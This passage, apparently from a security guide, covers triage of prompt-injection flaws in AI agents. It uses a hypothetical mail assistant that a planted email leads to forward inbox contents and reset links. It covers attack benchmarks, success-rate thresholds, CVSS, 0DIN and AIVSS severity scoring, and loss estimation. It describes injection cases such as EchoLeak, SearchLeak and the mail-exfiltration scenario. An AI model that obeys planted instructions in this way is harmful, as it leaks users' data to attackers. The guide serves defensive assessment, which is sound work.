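In one test from its July card, Anthropic replayed 1,130 attacks from a later contest, selected because they worked on many models. The attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. For the card's coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the contests. Shade had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to Opus 5. Its success rate was 0.56% when measured by attempt and 33% when measured by scenario, because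 it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios.

In browsing tests, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking on succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios. None succeeded once Anthropic added its strongest safeguards, which flag suspicious text and block dangerous tool calls. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but describes environments that already contain the attacks, so it is unclear whether anyone tailored an attack to those safeguards.

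OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, as VentureBeat points out. The jump to 65% in *BrowseSafe++* shows how poorly such a test measures the risk from an attacker who adapts. OpenAI has since acknowledged the wider problem. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes common robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models and presents an automated attacker trained to find new weaknesses.

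The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan funds these tests itself, but it also ran the contests and built Shade, so a weakness in its methods could affect most of the figures here.

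| Test | Adapted to the tested model? | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinska and colleagues | No, except for models in the game | Average score, not a success rate | 0.34 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Yes, by people | Attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Anthropic, replayed attacks on Opus 5 | No | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 in coding | Only to earlier models | Attempts; scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 |
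| *BrowseSafe++* | Yes, automatically | Tasks, with up to 64 attempts each | 31% to 95% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's tracker | Not stated | Success within 15 attacks | 2.3% to 94.3% |

None of these rates can replace a test of the mail assistant, because they average over many attacks, most of which fail. A researcher reports one attack because it worked, so a report of 60% reliability is plausible even if the agent's model has a benchmark rate below 1%.

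### Whether to require a minimum reliability

Some reward programs pay only for attacks that meet a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026), for example, requires 50% for attacks that hijack a user's agent. A minimum saves triagers a lot of work, because they have a 94% chance of reproducing an attack that works half the time within four attempts, but need about 300 attempts for a similar chance with one that works 1% of the time. It also excludes flukes, which matters because every model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest failed to resist attacks at least occasionally.

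The main objection to a minimum success rate is that an attacker can try again or write to more people. A high minimum also gives a researcher whose attack works 30% of the time a reason to hold it back while improving it, which leaves users exposed. Small tests also often misjudge attacks with success rates near the minimum. If an attack must succeed in at least 10 of 20 trials, one that works 60% of the time will fall short 13% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time will qualify 24% of the time. The mail assistant's flaw passes a 50% minimum if the program uses the observed success rate, but fails if the whole confidence interval must lie above 50%.

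For a zero-click attack by email, a minimum success rate of 50% per attempt is too high. A program could instead require a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, or 6.7% per attempt if the attempts are independent. That would still exclude flukes, and a triager could check it in an afternoon. A high minimum makes more sense when the attacker gets only one chance, for instance because a failure alerts the user.

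### Retesting after an update

A newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor. When Anthropic replayed attacks from a contest, they succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, but 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against two variants of its successor, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. A developer who moves an agent to a cheaper variant of a newer model could therefore make an old attack work better. Developers need to retest an agent after changing its safeguards as well as its model. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, the original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

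Small increases in an attack's success rate take many trials to detect. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the network company Cisco advises holding back a model for review if the success rate of the most effective attacks rises by more than three percentage points. A developer needs about 600 trials on each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

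Replaying the researcher's email doesn't fully test a fix, because a reworded version may still work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the version trained on 4,282 failed on 11. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. With only 40 tasks, the difference is weak evidence, although three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

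The mail assistant's developer should therefore test the fix with the original email and with new attacks written against the fixed version. If an email fails twenty times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. If the original email stops working because of an unrelated model update, the 60% rate still applies to the version the researcher attacked, and the developer should keep the email to test the next update.

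## Scoring severity

After the triager has traced what the mail assistant can reach and measured how often the email works, the developer still has to compare this flaw with the others waiting for a fix. A severity rating makes the flaws comparable by turning the findings into a level or a number. CVSS rates flaws in all kinds of software. Microsoft and the reward program 0DIN each publish guidelines for flaws in AI products, and OWASP's AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score for agents. None of the four has a field for a measured success rate.

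### CVSS 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System belongs to FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the system's eleven base metrics. An assessor picks a value for each, and a calculator converts the choices into a score. Five metrics describe what the attack requires. The other six describe its effect on confidentiality (whether outsiders can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

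| Base metric | Possible values | Mail assistant, demonstrated effect only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Low: the attacker sends one prepared email |
| Attack requirements | None, present | None |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | None: anyone can email the user |
| User interaction | None, passive, active | None: the assistant checks mail by itself |
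| Vulnerable system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | None, low or high for each | High, none, none |
| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability | None, low or high for each | None, none, none |

These values produce a score of 8.7. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical.

The last two rows are new in version 4.0. Earlier versions covered harm beyond the flawed product with a single metric, Scope, which users found confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, now defines the vulnerable system as the thing that has the flaw, and subsequent systems as whatever else an attack harms, which can include human safety.

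With an agent, it isn't obvious where the vulnerable system ends. The weakness is in the mail assistant, but the stolen messages come from a mailbox that another company runs. If the triager treats the mailbox as a subsequent system, the same theft scores one point less. The assistant had already fetched the messages when it leaked them, so it makes more sense to count the loss against the assistant. A developer should choose one approach and use it for every report so that its scores are comparable.

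The triager must also decide how much of the reach table to include in the score. OWASP advises rating subsequent impact on everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and connections. For the mail assistant, that includes the outside accounts an attacker could enter with a forwarded reset link, an effect graded as likely in the trace.

| Reading of the flaw | What changes in the metrics | Score | Level |
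|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated theft of messages | Nothing | 8.7 | High |
| The same theft, with the mailbox as a subsequent system | The high confidentiality impact moves to subsequent systems | 7.7 | High |
| Theft plus the likely effects | Low integrity impact on the assistant; high confidentiality and integrity impact on outside accounts | 9.3 | Critical |
| Theft that works only if the user opens the email | Passive user interaction | 7.1 | High |

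The flaw moves from the high band to critical if the triager rates the impacts on the outside accounts as high, but stays in the high band if the triager rates them as low. It is best to record both scores, 8.7 for what the researcher demonstrated and 9.3 with the likely effects, and to say which effects each one covers. Readers who saw only the 9.3 wouldn't know that nobody has yet taken over a shop account this way.

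The score also does not reflect the 60% success rate. A triager could argue that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and mark "attack requirements" as present, which would lower the score from 8.7 to 8.2. But the metric has only two values, so attacks that work 60% of the time and 1% of the time would both score 8.2.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that a CVSS base score measures severity rather than risk and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case figures that don't account for the particular system, and recommends adding two groups of metrics. Threat metrics record whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics describe the organization that runs the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System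 Version 4.0* labels scores by the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

Threat metrics can make a large difference to the score. If the researcher's email became public but nobody had used it in an attack, the score would fall from 8.7 to 7.7, because a base score without threat metrics is calculated as if attacks were under way.

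### Microsoft's levels for prompt injection

Under its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction by the user. If the attack needs one or more clicks, Microsoft rates it as Important, one level lower. Microsoft uses the classification as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

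The mail assistant's flaw would be Critical. A triager can reach that result within minutes, because theft of messages is enough and the untested effects, such as calendar changes, purchases and account takeovers, couldn't change the rating. But the table gives the same rating to much worse flaws, such as one that lets an email empty the mailbox, spend money and spread to other users.

By this table alone, the Copilot flaw SearchLeak would be Important because its victim had to click a link, while EchoLeak, another Copilot flaw, would be Critical because its final form needed no click. Both stole data that the employee's own account could open. The first version of EchoLeak also needed a click, so its rating would have risen once the researchers found a way to avoid the click. A triager who rates a one-click attack Important should at least spend some time looking for a version that needs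 no click.

The change matters less in CVSS. The mail assistant's score drops from 8.7 to 7.1 if the user has to open the email, but both scores are in the high band.

The prompt injection table also does not distinguish between kinds of data, so a lunch order and a payroll password both count as another user's data. Microsoft's separate classification for online services bases the severity of most flaws on the sensitivity of the data they expose. Payment data, customer data and software tokens are "Highly Confidential", and flaws that expose them are generally Critical. Confidential source code is one class lower, and flaws that expose it are generally Important. Real-time location data is in the "General" class, along with postal codes not linked to a person.

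That last choice would surprise anyone whose movements an attacker had tracked, and it suggests that the classes fit a company's records better than a person's mailbox. A developer using them for a mail agent would need to add classes for things like medical letters and password reset links. The triager also usually can't read users' mail to see which class applies.

### 0DIN's four dimensions

0DIN pays researchers for flaws in AI products that other companies make. It started in 2024 with attacks that make a model produce prohibited text, and added attacks on agents in March 2026. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) explains that 0DIN's older scoring formula, which rewards prohibited answers for being useful and wide-ranging, doesn't fit agents. 0DIN evaluates attacks on agents along four dimensions instead.

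| Dimension | Levels | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Violation class | Read, write, execute | Read |
| Impact | Low, medium, high | Medium for message histories; high if the attacker can get credentials |
| Attack vector | Active deception (low), passive trigger (medium), zero-click (high) | Zero-click |
| Scope | One product, a class of products, products across several vendors and categories | One product, as far as anyone has tested |

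In Eddings's examples of read violations, exposing internal documentation is low impact, exposing conversation histories or source code is medium, and exposing credentials or personal data at scale is high. These levels are more informative than Microsoft's two because they separate the theft the researcher demonstrated from the theft of reset links that probably follows. The triager can see what a further test would have to show to move the flaw from medium to high.

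Deleting a calendar event is a write violation, probably of low impact, since that level covers temporary changes to private data. Some of the mail assistant's other effects are harder to classify. An unauthorized purchase changes the state of a bank account, so it may count as a write violation too, but the examples of write violations all involve data, settings or code. A message sent in the owner's name to cheat a customer is also hard to classify. These effects are central to an agent that handles mail and money, so a developer who adopts the dimensions should write examples for them.

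The difference between a zero-click attack and a passive trigger is also unclear. 0DIN defines a passive trigger as one that needs the victim to do something routine, such as opening a file. Yet its example of a top-value zero-click attack is a poisoned item on the code-sharing site GitHub that takes effect when the user asks an agent to review it, which is also routine. EchoLeak took effect when an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, so it could be classed as either. The mail assistant doesn't raise this problem because it fetches new mail without anyone asking.

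An attack that works only if the victim pastes a prompt into the agent earns nothing, since the victim would be giving the instructions.

0DIN publishes no formula for combining the dimensions. The most valuable reports combine high impact, a zero-click vector and several affected products. "Scope" is the number of affected products, regardless of how many people use them. That measure makes sense for 0DIN, which looks across the whole industry, but a developer rating its own agent would mainly learn from it whether to warn other companies.

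### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

AIVSS produces a single number, as CVSS does. Project leader Ken Huang announced version 0.8, apparently the latest, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. A version 3.1 score isn't suitable because that version's metrics have a different structure. The assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors that, according to OWASP, make technical flaws more dangerous.

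| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad tools with a lot of authority | 1.0 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot on identical input, with weak guardrails | 1.0 |
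| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles, or crosses between customers, while running | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools, control flow or code | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | | **7.0** |

Several of these scores are judgment calls. The assistant uses a different token for each user, which may or may not count as changing identity, and its saved notes only slightly alter its later behaviour. OWASP's examples of powerful tools are cloud and database controls, so a cautious assessor might give a mailbox and a stored card 0.5. Reasonable assessors could reach any sum from 5.5 to 8.0.

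Two formulas then produce the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

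Suppose the mail assistant had a flaw with a medium CVSS score of 5.0 and a working example. The uplift would be 5 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 3.395, which raises the score to 8.4. Strong safeguards would lower that score to 5.6.

For the forwarding flaw, AIVSS raises the score for the demonstrated effect from 8.7 to 9.6, and the score that includes the likely effects from 9.3 to 9.8. If the mailbox is treated as a subsequent system, the score rises from 7.7 to 9.3. All three AIVSS scores are critical, so AIVSS removes most of the disagreement between the CVSS scores, but only by pushing every score towards the top of the scale.

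The mitigation factor affects the score more. The assistant had its standard filters on during the test. If the assessor considers them partial mitigation, the score drops from 9.6 to 8.0 and the flaw is no longer critical. OWASP keeps the factor at 1.00 by default unless someone can demonstrate safeguards that materially reduce the danger. The attack got past the filters in 12 of 20 trials, which is a good reason to keep the default.

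### The reasons behind the design

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. In its example, a flaw that lets an attacker inject database commands is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The uplift therefore closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and a larger part for more capable agents.

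The threat multiplier is nearly the same for a working example as for a real attack, because an attack on an agent is often ordinary text. Anyone who has the text can reuse it, and OWASP expects attackers' own AI systems to turn descriptions of flaws into working attacks. The earlier distinction between a public email and an actual attack lowered the forwarding flaw's CVSS score by a full point, but it lowers the AIVSS uplift by at most 3%.

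The mitigation factor goes no lower than 0.67 because OWASP judges that no safeguard can anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do. OWASP calls this value provisional. Its contributors agreed on it among themselves and intend to adjust it once organizations report how well their safeguards work.

The project has good reason to want something beyond CVSS, because an agent's permissions change what an attacker can do with a flaw, as they did with Hardy's compiler. But CVSS 4.0 already covers much of that difference if the assessor rates subsequent systems as OWASP advises. The mail assistant's access to reset links raises the CVSS score from 8.7 to 9.3, and the same access to mail then counts again under Tools.

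Approval before sending could lower the severity score twice, once through the Autonomy factor and again through the mitigation factor. The non-determinism factor seems to move the score in the wrong direction for a flaw like this one, because a less predictable assistant scores higher even if its unpredictability is what makes the attack fail in 40% of trials.

### Where the formula breaks down

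Let k stand for (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier. With no mitigation, the two formulas combine into one:

score = 10k + (1 − k) × CVSS

For a given agent and threat level, the score rises linearly with CVSS. The mail assistant has k = 0.679, so its score is 6.79 + 0.321 × CVSS, and each extra CVSS point adds only about a third of a point. Every unmitigated flaw in the assistant with a working example therefore scores at least 6.8, and any with a CVSS score of 6.8 or more is critical. None of these flaws is rated low, and only the most trivial are rated medium.

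The effect is stronger in a more capable agent. With a factor sum of 9 and the same multiplier, a CVSS score of 0.1 becomes 8.7 and a score of 9.4 becomes 9.9. Almost the whole CVSS range is compressed into 1.2 points, so the result depends much more on the agent than on the flaw.

Two careful assessors could give the same flaw very different AIVSS scores because OWASP's scoring table and its worked examples treat the factors differently. The table defines each factor as a characteristic that the agent has or lacks. An assessor who follows it literally will give the trivial 0.1 flaw a factor sum of 9 and a score of 8.7. The worked examples generally score a factor by its relevance to the attack. In one, a flaw that only produces inaccurate answers gets 0 for Tools because no tool plays a part. If an assessor did the same for the 0.1 flaw and arrived at a sum of 2, its score would be 2.0.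 A developer that uses AIVSS should require assessors to score only the factors that the attack uses.

Even with that restraint, OWASP's own ten examples cluster near the top of the AIVSS scale. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with one low, three medium, three high and three critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with three high and seven critical. When so many flaws are rated critical, the rating no longer helps a developer choose which to fix first.

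One of the examples also scores the wrong agent. It describes a criminal who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone and extort money from a chief executive, and the factor scores describe the criminal's deepfake system, including its autonomy and its voice and video tools. A company can't lower those scores by changing its own product.

Strong mitigation causes the opposite problem by capping scores at 6.7, because no score can exceed 10 before mitigation. A flaw with a CVSS score of 10 that criminals are actively exploiting would be rated medium, below the trivial flaw at 8.7. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "risk floor", but the mitigation factor applies to the whole sum and can take the result well below that score.

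Its definition of strong mitigation prevents the worst of this, at least for careful assessors. It requires safeguards to be effective, validated and enforceable under real conditions. If an attack still works with the safeguards running, they don't meet this definition, so a newly demonstrated flaw should rarely get 0.67. The factor is more useful for scoring what remains after a fix.

Assessors can also mistake a weakness for a safeguard. An agent may get only 0.5 for Tools because it has an allowlist of tools or commands. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which commands ran. Allowlisted commands could then run the attacker's code, and the allowlist made this easier because Cursor ran those commands without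 asking for approval.

AIVSS is more useful when the assessor looks at the uplift separately. In OWASP's example of the inaccurate answers, the uplift of 5.0 is more than twice the CVSS score of 2.1. In such cases, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because patching the technical flaw would barely lower the score. The forwarding flaw has an uplift of only 0.9 against a CVSS score of 8.7, but the developer would still do better to restrict who the assistant can write to, because no patch reliably stops a language model from following planted instructions.

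### Published scores of agent flaws

A triager who wants to check a score against those of similar flaws has little to compare it with. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 records under the weakness class that covers prompt injection. The newest is a flaw in the software development platform GitLab from October 2026. The list is surely incomplete, because a record appears only if someone has assigned it that class.

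The better-known scores are often for a different kind of flaw. Help Net Security reports a 9.6 for CVE-2025-6514, which lets an attacker run code remotely and affects MCP infrastructure that hundreds of thousands of developers use. Eddings cites a 9.3 for CVE-2025-68664, which let attackers extract secrets and affected LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. His figure of 847 million downloads doesn't show how many systems were exposed, since one developer can download a package many times.

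Neither score is a good guide to severity in the mail assistant. Both are for software components that many products share, and a component's score can't reflect what each product lets its agent do. The triager also needs to check which CVSS version a published score comes from before comparing it with another score or entering it into AIVSS.

Copying a score from OWASP's examples can also understate a flaw's severity. OWASP's catalogue of risks describes the mail assistant's flaw almost exactly: an email makes an agent search the inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the original message. The catalogue puts this scenario under "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", but the worked example for that category is the inaccurate-answers flaw, which has a CVSS score of 2.1. Someone who used that score for the mail assistant instead of scoring its flaw would start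 6.6 points too low.

### Why the reward can't be proportional to the score

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws by severity without measuring how much more severe one flaw is than another. An increase from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same difference in harm or financial loss as an increase from 9.0 to 10.0.

OWASP therefore says assessors shouldn't average scores and should treat scores in the same band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority. A difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, still matters.

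The first rule is sound, but it raises a question about the formula. The levels 0, 0.5 and 1 are also ordinal, because nothing shows that full autonomy is twice as dangerous as partial autonomy, or that full autonomy matters as much as full opacity. Adding ten such levels is therefore no safer than averaging scores. The second rule relies heavily on the bands, treating 7.0 and 8.9 as equal but separating 6.9 from 7.0, at boundaries that OWASP took from CVSS for consistency. The project is also working on decision trees, which would lead an assessor through questions to an action and may suit this kind of information better.

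An ordinal scale cannot justify rewards proportional to the score, because only the order of its scores has meaning. If a program pays $1,000 per point, it pays twice as much for a flaw scored 9.8 as for one scored 4.9. Replacing every score with its square divided by ten would keep all flaws in the same order but change these two scores to 9.6 and 2.4, so the program would pay four times as much for the first flaw as for the second. An ordinal scale provides no basis for choosing between the two ratios.

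Payment tables with a fixed amount for each severity level avoid this problem because they use only the order of the levels. The company has to justify the amounts in some other way.

Basing bounties on AIVSS scores would also distort researchers' incentives. At $1,000 per point, the flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 in the highly capable agent would earn $8,700, and the one with a CVSS score of 9.4 would earn $9,900. A researcher could earn more by reporting several trivial flaws in powerful agents than by spending months on a serious one.

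## Estimating the loss in money

The forwarding flaw in the mail assistant scores 8.7 for severity, but the developer can't tell from that score whether to expect a loss of $8,000 or $8 million. Estimating the loss requires other inputs, most of which are much less certain than anything in the severity score.

### The formula

loss if exploited = users targeted × reliability × mean loss per victim + response costs

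expected loss = probability of exploitation before the fix × loss if exploited

| Input | Value for the mail assistant | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exploitation before the fix | 5%, with a fix after 30 days | Assumption |
| Users targeted | 4,000, or 2% of all users | Assumption |
| Reliability | 60% | The researcher's 20 trials |
| Mean loss per victim | $600 | Assumption |
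| Response costs | $250,000 | Assumption, compared with insurance claims below |

If someone exploits the flaw, 4,000 × 0.6 = 2,400 users become victims. They lose 2,400 × $600 = $1.44 million, and the response costs bring the total to $1.69 million. The expected loss is 5% of that, or $84,500.

The $600 is an average over everyone whose mail the assistant forwards, including the many who lose nothing. It also covers every effect in the reach table, from stolen reset links to false invoices, so it's the least precise of the five inputs.

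Response costs include only what an attack would add, such as investigating it, notifying users and answering their claims. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends measuring a loss against a stated baseline. The baseline here is that the developer fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it. The estimate excludes the engineers' time on the fix because it costs the same either way.

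*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses a similar calculation, severity × probability × usage, where usage might be the number of calls to the model. That suits an insurer who covers ordinary mistakes, which increase as people use an agent more. For a security flaw, the number of users targeted is a better measure than usage because the attacker chooses how many users to target.

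### Which inputs matter most

In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their original values. The range for reliability is the 95% confidence interval from the 20 trials. The other ranges are judgments about what could plausibly happen.

| Input | Range | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Users targeted | 400 to 40,000 | $19,700 to $732,500 |
| Mean loss per victim | $100 to $3,000 | $24,500 to $372,500 |
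| Probability of exploitation | 1% to 20% | $16,900 to $338,000 |
| Response costs | $100,000 to $1 million | $77,000 to $122,000 |
| Reliability | 39% to 78% | $59,300 to $106,100 |

The number of users targeted affects the expected loss most. Reliability and response costs affect it least, and about equally. Even if the attack never failed, the expected loss would rise only to $132,500, so another 80 trials would improve the estimate very little, although they might show whether the report meets a program's minimum success rate. The triager would learn more by finding out whether the developer's mail filters would detect the same email arriving in 40,000 inboxes.

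The developer has the most control over the probability of exploitation, because that probability depends on how long the fix takes. If the daily risk stays constant, a 5% chance over 30 days becomes 14.3% over 90 days (1 − 0.95³), and the expected loss rises to about $241,000. A fix within a day would cut the expected loss to about $2,900. The daily risk probably isn't constant, since it would jump if the email leaked or a second person found the flaw.

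There is little evidence for the 5%. Nobody has reported victims of the two Copilot flaws or the Gemini attacks, but no exploitation in three cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. General breach statistics are too broad to help much. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical firm's chance of a significant security incident at 9.3% a year, but that figure covers every route into a company, not the use of one particular flaw within a month.

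### How FAIR divides up the risk

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for expressing security risk in money. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that the better-known guidance from standards bodies doesn't prescribe any single way to estimate loss frequency or size from data. FAIR treats the two separately, using categories set out in The Open Group's *O-RT Standard*.

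loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

A threat event is an attempt by an attacker, and vulnerability is the share of attempts that cause a loss. For the mail assistant, the period is the 30 days before the fix instead of a year. A 5% chance of 4,000 malicious emails in that period gives an average of 200 threat events. With a vulnerability of 60%, 120 of these are loss events. At $600 each, they cost $72,000. Adding 5% of the response costs, or $12,500, gives $84,500 again.

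An analyst can break these quantities down further. Threat event frequency, for instance, depends on how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they are to act when they do. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) advises estimating those two only if a proposed control would change one of them or the decision-maker asks. This is sensible for an agent flaw, because multiplying two guesses is unlikely to be more accurate than guessing the frequency directly.

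FAIR also divides the size of a loss into primary and secondary parts. In *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), primary loss covers downtime and containing the incident, while secondary loss covers legal liability, fines and damage to reputation. Both are losses to a single organization. If the mail assistant's developer applied FAIR only to itself, it would count only the part of the users' $1.44 million that they could make it pay, whereas the $84,500 covers losses to everyone.

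### Simulation with ranges

A single expected loss doesn't show how much the loss could vary. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates this variation by drawing each input at random from a range, calculating the loss, and repeating this thousands of times. *From Reconnaissance to Response* used 10,000 repetitions for the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The mean simulated loss was $92.58 million, and 95% of the results were below $122.03 million.

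The 95th percentile is only about 1.3 times the mean, which is surprisingly close for a cyberattack. One reason is that the simulation used PERT distributions, which an analyst defines by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. No draw can go above the maximum. The mean of a PERT distribution is:

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6

If the triager enters a minimum of 150, a most likely value of 1,500 and a maximum of 15,000 for the number of users targeted, the mean is 3,525. If she raises the maximum, which is usually the value she knows least about, to all 200,000 users, the mean rises to about 34,400, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

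*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) estimates the loss if someone poisons the data behind a ranking algorithm, using minimum, most likely and maximum values. Over 1,000 draws, the average annual loss is $55,884, and the middle 80% of results run from $30,743 to $87,879. This spread comes from the ranges the analyst entered, so it doesn't include any kind of loss that nobody thought of.

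A lognormal distribution, which has no maximum, is a common alternative. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests fitting one to published median and 95th-percentile losses and combining it with the frequency of incidents. The result is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any given amount.

For the mail assistant, suppose the number of users targeted has a median of 1,500 and a 90% range from 150 to 15,000, which keeps the mean at 4,000. Suppose also the average loss per victim has a 90% range from about $75 to $1,860, which makes its mean $600. With the other inputs fixed, the curve follows directly from these distributions, and a simulation with enough draws would approach it.

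| Total loss | Chance of exceeding it before the fix |
|---|---|
| $0 | 5% |
| $585,000 | 2.5% |
| $1.69 million | 1% |
| $5.8 million | 0.25% |
| $18 million | 0.05% |

The developer will almost certainly never have a loss close to $84,500. There is a 95% chance that no attack happens, and an attack would cost at least the $250,000 spent on the response. If an attack happens, there is only about a one in five chance that it costs more than the mean of $1.69 million.

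The calculation multiplies averages, which is only safe if the inputs are uncorrelated. That is doubtful for the number of users targeted and the loss per victim, because an attacker who emails 50 finance directors will probably take more from each than one who emails everybody. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of these two inputs, the victims' average total loss would halve and the expected loss would fall to about $49,000. *R-BED* points out that expected losses from separate sources, by contrast, can always be added, whether or not they are independent.

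### Data on loss per victim

An attacker who controls someone's email can commit business email compromise, which means impersonating a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this fraud in the United States and abroad, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. It also counts about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint.

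The takeover figures are less reliable than they appear. An earlier FBI warning, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), reported more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses in the first eleven months of the same year. That is more complaints in less time, with a lower average loss of about $51,000. The warning defines account takeover as unauthorized access to bank, payroll or health savings accounts, so neither average applies to a shop account that an attacker enters with a forwarded reset link.

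Insurance claims give a lower figure for business email compromise. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined claims by US companies from 2019 to 2025 and found a median loss in the mid-$50,000s, with occasional losses of $10 million. Verizon describes the same false-invoice fraud that the mail assistant's flaw would make possible, so the loss from a successful fraud should be fairly similar.

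FBI complaints and insurance claims can't be used to estimate how often such a fraud succeeds. People file them because something went wrong, so the records leave out thieves who read a mailbox and find nothing useful. Losses also vary widely among FBI complaints. The 191,561 people who complained of phishing or forged senders lost an average of about $1,100.

The assumed mean loss of $600 per victim would result if 99% of victims lost $100 each and 1% lost $50,000 each to a false invoice. In that case, 24 of the 2,400 victims would bear more than 80% of the total loss. If 2% lost $50,000, the mean would be about $1,100 and the flaw's expected loss about $144,000. Nobody has measured the share of victims who would lose that much to a hijacked mail agent, and researchers can't measure it by testing their own mailboxes.

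| Source | Figure | How far it applies to the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, business email compromise | $123,000 on average | The size applies to false invoices; the frequency doesn't |
| FBI, account takeover | $76,500 on average | Only if the attacker reaches a financial account |
| Verizon, business email compromise | Median in the mid-$50,000s | As for the FBI's figure, but only for companies |
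| Verizon, all claims | Median $83,000 | Poorly: includes ransomware and other unrelated attacks |
| Cyentia Institute, all incidents | Median $603,000 | Poorly: the same problem, with larger incidents |

The last two medians differ by a factor of seven because they come from different records. Cyentia used disclosures, company filings and lawsuits, which tend to cover incidents big enough to become public. Verizon used insurance claims, excluding claims where the insurer paid nothing. Both regard their amounts as conservative, since neither includes every indirect cost.

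### Recovery and response costs

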